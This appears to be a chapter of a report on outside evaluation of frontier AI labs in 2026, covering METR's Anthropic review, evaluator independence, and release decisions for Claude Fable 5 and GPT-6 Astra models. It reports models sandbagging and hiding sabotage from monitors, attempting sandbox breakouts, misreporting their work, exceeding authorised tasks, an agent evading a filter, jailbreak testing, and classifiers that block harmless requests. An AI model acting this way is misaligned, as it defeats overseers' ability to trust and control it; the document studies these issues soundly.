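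METR saw no sign that shortages of computing power, data or ideas would stop progress over the next year. But its view of these limits changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose that material had been redacted, and say which findings depended on that material. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

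McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that disclosing them would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying.

An evaluator can therefore have deep access without giving the public strong evidence. METR relied on Anthropic's word much less than an auditor at the lowest assurance level would, but readers of the public report have to trust METR for much of what they read. They have some reason to do so, because METR published unwelcome conclusions and disclosed the gaps. A second reviewer with access to the full report could reduce readers' reliance on METR without revealing anything to competitors. Alternatively, Congress could subpoena the evidence, as Mowshowitz suggests.

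### Did METR contradict Anthropic's risk report?

METR read the public and private versions of the August report and other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Rodriguez reports that a calculation using Anthropic's private numbers gave 1.97.

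METR contradicted the impression the August report gave but did not prove its wording false, because a factor of 1.97 is less than 2. Someone told only that the factor was below 2 could easily have imagined 1.3, and would not have guessed that it was within 2 per cent of a threshold for stronger safeguards. The measurement is also too imprecise to show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed it, judging from her colleagues' report and the wording of the policy.

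McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was accelerating research. He promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy, with new steps to strengthen safety and security. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic later said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic based this on the current pace of progress and on what it expected from its next models, and said it was still evaluating the implications.

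METR's finding may have influenced that admission, but so may Anthropic's own analysis or its lawyers, since companies can be sued for misleading investors. Neither McCandlish's statement nor the filing, as Rodriguez describes it, identified a safeguard that had changed or a release that Anthropic had delayed because of METR's work.

The finding matters for safe deployment because a faster pace leaves less time to check each model before it helps build the next one. It doesn't show whether any particular Claude model is safe for a given use.

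### Who chooses and pays the evaluators?

Anthropic and OpenAI each choose who assesses them. Reuters reported that both had also sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, although a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main flaw is that bank examiners work for the regulator, so a bank can't choose or dismiss them. Some critics think only government regulation can solve this problem and point to conflicts of interest in accounting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

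Gujarat's polluting factories both chose and paid their auditors. METR avoids the payment problem because it takes no payment for risk assessments and is funded by donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public institutions, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It still depends on developers for access, and its reviewers of the Hugging Face breach acknowledged that pressure. But its record is reassuring. It criticised Anthropic's February report in May, and Anthropic gave it much deeper access later that year.

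Other evaluators have closer commercial ties to the companies. Anthropic plans to work with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to a joint effort on safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware. Even if Faculty's staff are honest, a relationship of that size is hard to reconcile with the Forum's condition on other significant business.

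Mowshowitz, citing The Information's report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, says Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer that would have been worth more than $5 billion. The refusal is a sign of independence, but Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's new role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Such work could well make models safer, but it is weaker as public verification because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

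### Can six people do the job?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and wants the number of evaluators to grow as models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security is more positive and hopes employee-level access becomes standard.

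Six people can't read everything, as Krell says, but they don't have to if they can choose what to examine without warning, as the engineers who re-measured pollution in Gujarat did. A small team would be much less effective if the company chose the sample, which is one reason METR's broad access at Anthropic matters more than its team's size. Apollo also has six people, but its work is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. It may be able to test those claims in four months and still leave most of OpenAI's activities unexamined.

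### Trade secrets

Developers have legitimate security reasons to limit evaluators' access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists dangers that include model theft, accidental leaks and stolen passwords. The work, which Google supported, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It describes a deadlock in which developers restrict access because of these dangers, leaving evaluators without the information they need. Its proposals include standard levels of access, time limits, and sharing only what a particular evaluation requires.

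METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so either company could worry that evaluators might reveal its secrets to the other. According to Clubic, METR's embedded team at Anthropic therefore keeps its work from other METR staff, even those who work with Anthropic on different projects. This protects secrets but also prevents colleagues from checking the team's reasoning or noticing that two developers have the same problem.

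Secrecy is hardest to justify when the hidden information is also the evidence of risk, as in METR's study of acceleration. The October agreement narrows Anthropic's rights to redact, but Anthropic can still redact model architecture, and it also regards details of training and computing power as commercial secrets. It is therefore unclear how much more METR could have published about the acceleration under the new terms.

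### The dismissals at OpenAI

Before announcing its evaluators, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. All three later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face breach. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" and argued that embedded auditing will work only if auditors have the same access as employees and aren't hired for one specific job.

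Boise State Public Radio reports the former employees' concerns and OpenAI's defence of the evaluator programme, but not the company's reasons for the dismissals. Korbak's role gave him direct knowledge of how OpenAI deals with outside reviewers. He may resent losing his job, but his complaint about narrow access matches the terms Apollo published. An outside inquiry could fairly ask about retaliation, given the timing and his role, but these don't establish it.

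The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. The Forum's conditions protect evaluators from retaliation but don't mention the staff who talk to them. An evaluator could take silence from an AI developer's employees as a good sign only if those employees had the kind of legal protection that aircraft manufacturers' employees have.

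## Release decisions that turned on test results

Test results changed several releases of AI models in 2026, although most of the tests were the developers' own. Most of these release decisions were about cybersecurity, where the same skill helps both people who repair software and people who break into it. In the four-cell measure, a model can therefore be in several cells, depending on its use. It may be open to everyone for checking code but closed both to criminals who would use it to attack a hospital and to the hospital's security staff, who would have used it well.

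### Claude Fable 5's release, suspension and return

When Anthropic first previewed its Mythos-class models, it said that wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On 9 June 2026 it released one such model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers as Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed. Much of the protection came from classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic deliberately set them to block some harmless requests too. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the safeguards triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions on average.

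Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours trying to get around these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Given its earlier condition, Anthropic would probably have limited the model to selected partners if it had been unable to test the safeguards.

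Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. Anthropic could not reliably check people's nationality as they used the models, so it switched them off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the decision to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit code.

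Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government more early access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. It isn't clear whether the classifier, the tests or the promises persuaded the government. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

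Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order, but Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. If Anthropic is right, Amazon's finding was accurate and the government's response was disproportionate. Users lost Fable 5 for 19 days, almost a quarter of the 12 weeks before Anthropic released its successor, while other models on sale could do what Amazon had reported. The suspension therefore mostly stopped safe uses. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one.

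Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. It argues that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, since every developer's safeguards have them. It has proposed scoring a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
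- how much work it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison is correct. An agreed scale would make such disputes easier to settle, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft this one, so companies that sell AI models would be helping to set the standard for recalling them.

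### GPT-6 Astra's restricted release

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's own policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the policy's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

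OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the decisive tests. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known flaws. Since Astra might have seen some of the material during training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better on this version than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In tests led by experts, it also escaped from a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

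OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September with different limits for different users. The public version can review code for security problems but won't write exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers received the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to add other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky face more refusals than ordinary ones. A monitoring system can stop any user's task if it detects signs that the model is doing something unauthorised. OpenAI warns that these protections will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

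In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count only the models' own refusals, not the effect of the classifiers. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did.

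The zero is encouraging, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes hid sabotage. OpenAI has mostly seen this behaviour under such instructions, and Astra broke fewer safety rules overall. Even so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about a model that can hide bad behaviour.

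Without the cybersecurity tests, OpenAI would probably have released Astra earlier, with safeguards closer to those of GPT-5.6. It is hard to tell how much earlier. Only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the delay came partly from the general pause after the Hugging Face breach and partly from extra safety work. The restrictions allowed ordinary uses of Astra but kept its strongest attack skills from criminals and, at least at first, from defenders outside the test group.

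### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 1 September Anthropic replaced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Like their predecessors, the two are one model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, but requests to write exploits, test a network's defences or answer research questions in the life sciences go to Anthropic's Opus models. Approved users can do some of this work with Mythos 5.1.

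Anthropic tested how much the model could help with biological and chemical weapons, using automated evaluations, attempts by experts to misuse it, and an exercise that paired biologists with AI experts. Anthropic concluded that the model was more capable than Mythos 5 but still below the next risk level in its policy, and kept the same biology safeguards on Mythos 5.1. For cybersecurity, two outside organisations and the testing firm Gray Swan tried to defeat Fable 5.1's safeguards. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

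These results supported a release that was wider than Fable 5's because it let the public search for vulnerabilities. Without them, Anthropic would probably have kept the old limits. It expects its cybersecurity safeguards to interrupt users of its coding tool about 60 per cent less often per session than before. Part of that reduction comes from permitting work that Anthropic used to block, so the figure doesn't show that the classifiers became 60 per cent more accurate. The earlier safeguards presumably also included the stricter classifier added before Fable 5 returned, so some of the reduction may have only undone its effects. The biology figure is easier to interpret. Anthropic's latest safeguards flag harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine 85 per cent less often than the safeguards it launched with Fable 5.

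Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them gives a rare estimate of how much safeguards reduce a model's usefulness to legitimate users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8. The safeguards seem to have reduced the number of tasks completed by about one-twelfth, although some of the gap could be chance.

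### Checking the user

A request to write an exploit may come from a bank testing its own systems or from a thief. If the developer can't tell them apart, it has to allow such requests from everyone or refuse them all. Checking who is asking lets the developer allow the bank's request and refuse the thief's.

Suppose 10,000 people want access to an AI model's exploit-writing function. Each defender who gets it produces a benefit of 1, and each attacker who gets it causes a loss of 1,000. In this example, the benefits exceed the losses only if the check on who gets access admits more than 1,000 defenders for every attacker.

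| | Defenders admitted | Attackers admitted | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed to everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open to everyone; 100 are attackers | 9,900 | 100 | −90,100 |
| Check admits 80% of defenders and 2% of attackers | 7,920 | 2 | 5,920 |
| Check admits 80% of defenders and 10% of attackers | 7,920 | 10 | −2,080 |
| Check admits 80% and 2%, but 500 applicants are attackers | 7,600 | 10 | −2,400 |

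With the better check, the developer can safely open a function that it would otherwise have to keep closed, even though the check turns away 1,980 defenders. If the check admits more than about 8 per cent of attackers, keeping the function closed is better. In the last row, the check is as accurate as the better one, but the programme has attracted more attackers, so the programme does more harm than good. TRUSTe's privacy certificates had a similar problem with the websites that applied for them.

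Anthropic runs two verification programmes. Its Cyber Verification Program gives security workers some Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic plans to add Mythos-class models soon. Its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, had enrolled its first participants by September. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

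These checks can admit the wrong people. An attacker may invent a company or steal a password from a genuine one, and an honest company may employ someone who misuses the model. The checks only establish who users are when they apply, so developers also need to monitor what approved users do later. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly so that it could study jailbreaks, and acknowledged that this hurt it with customers. Under a new system, business customers will store the data themselves and, by default, carry out any human review. That protects their privacy but is a weak safeguard if the customer is misusing the model.

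Checks can also exclude people who would use a model well. An independent researcher may find it harder to prove a legitimate purpose than a large security company. In September Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to certain American organisations, so a hospital abroad could not get it however good its security team was. Nationality is a poor substitute for purpose, and the Fable 5 order shows what can happen when a developer can't verify even nationality.

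### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, for complex work with less human help, but on 28 September it announced that it had dropped the plan. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Vetting users would not have solved these problems, because the model itself misbehaved.

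NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less likely to give up on hard tasks. This may be related to the fault, since a model that keeps trying has more chances to find a forbidden way around an obstacle. Jain also said that GPT-6.1 did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not identify, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

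This is the clearest case here of a developer's own tests changing a decision. OpenAI had planned a launch and cancelled it, citing the test results, so without them it would probably have released GPT-6.1 in October. But other events may also have made it more cautious. Eight days earlier, one of its agents had got past an internet filter during training.

Withholding GPT-6.1 kept it from long unsupervised jobs, where exceeding its instructions could do the most harm. It also kept the model from safer uses, such as drafting a document that someone would read before sending. Customers probably lost little, because they still had GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 was due, depending on the intended date in October.

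OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Inaccurate reporting was one reason OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. Press reports don't give GPT-6.1's scores, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met a standard that GPT-6.1 had missed or OpenAI lowered the standard. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising tests. For this reason, and because he expects test results to become more misleading over time, Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground.

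OpenAI made GPT-6.2 refuse more high-risk cybersecurity requests by default after tests showed how well it could exploit software flaws. In an OpenAI test using recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choosing in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the model also found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems during tests by the security firm Irregular, although it failed all 15 of the hardest challenges. OpenAI concedes that GPT-6.2 is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work, though defenders who can keep using the older model lose little.

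### Where outside testers mattered

| Decision | Developer's own tests | Outside testers | Main effect on the four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release Fable 5 | Tested the safeguards | Governments and private firms also tested them | Opened ordinary uses; withheld some safe security work |
| Suspend Fable 5 | Came after the order | Amazon's finding led to the order | Withheld mostly safe uses, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
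| Restore Fable 5 | Tested the new classifier | A US government centre tested old and new safeguards | Reopened those uses, with more false alarms |
| Restrict GPT-6 Astra | Main basis for the Critical finding | The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research tested alignment | Opened ordinary uses; withheld attack skills from criminals and many defenders |
| Widen Fable 5.1's uses | Main basis | Two organisations and Gray Swan tested the cyber safeguards | Opened vulnerability searches to the public |
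| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Only reported basis | None reported | Withheld unsafe uses and some safe ones |
| Restrict GPT-6.2 Astra | Showed greater cyber skill | Irregular found further evidence of it | Opened ordinary uses; withheld more security work |

Outsiders most clearly influenced Fable 5's suspension and return, when a government with power over access acted on their findings. In most of the other cases, outsiders tested the model or its safeguards, but the developers don't say what they would have decided without those tests. OpenAI might well have tightened the restrictions without Irregular's results, because its own tests had already shown that GPT-6.2 was better at attacks than GPT-6 Astra.

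A tester outside the company isn't necessarily fully independent. Amazon offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service and was helping Anthropic develop the jailbreak scale. It had commercial reasons both to find faults before its customers did and to get Fable 5 back on sale, though this doesn't make its report less accurate.

### Did testing make release possible or delay it?

Anthropic and OpenAI say testing helped them release powerful models safely, and the record is consistent with this. Anthropic made wider access to its Mythos-class models conditional on adequate safeguards, and OpenAI released Astra within a month of warning that it might be dangerous. Without a way to separate dangerous uses from ordinary ones, each company would have had to choose between releasing everything and releasing nothing.

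The record also fits the view that testing held back useful systems. Astra came out weeks later than it might have, users lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and defenders still have to apply for tools that could help them repair software. Delay can make people less safe if attackers find flaws in that software in the meantime.

Both explanations predict the same sequence, in which a developer tests a model and then releases it late or with restrictions. They differ on what would have happened without the tests, which nobody observed. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept Fable 5 for its partners, testing widened the range of safe uses. If Anthropic would otherwise have released the model to everyone with lighter safeguards, testing prevented some safe uses and possibly some attacks. This section's estimates of what each company would have done are guesses based on its earlier statements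 and plans.

A comparison group would need similar models released without such tests, and none of the obvious rivals qualifies. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 too, and the government also asked for limits on it. The cases aren't independent, because they involve two competing companies and closely related models over about five months. Both the test results and the Hugging Face breach affected several of the later decisions. Companies also choose which decisions to announce, so a developer that ignored a bad result might leave no public record.

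No one can count the attacks that restrictions prevented. If no major attack using Astra occurs, the safeguards may have worked, or attackers may have had other tools that were good enough.

Developers could run a fair comparison to answer a smaller question, whether giving verified users more access does more good than harm. If a programme had more qualified applicants than places, the developer could choose at random which ones to admit first. Researchers could then compare how many serious flaws each group repaired and how often someone misused the model or stole access to it. Misuse might be too rare to measure among a few hundred organisations, but the benefits to defenders should be easier to detect.
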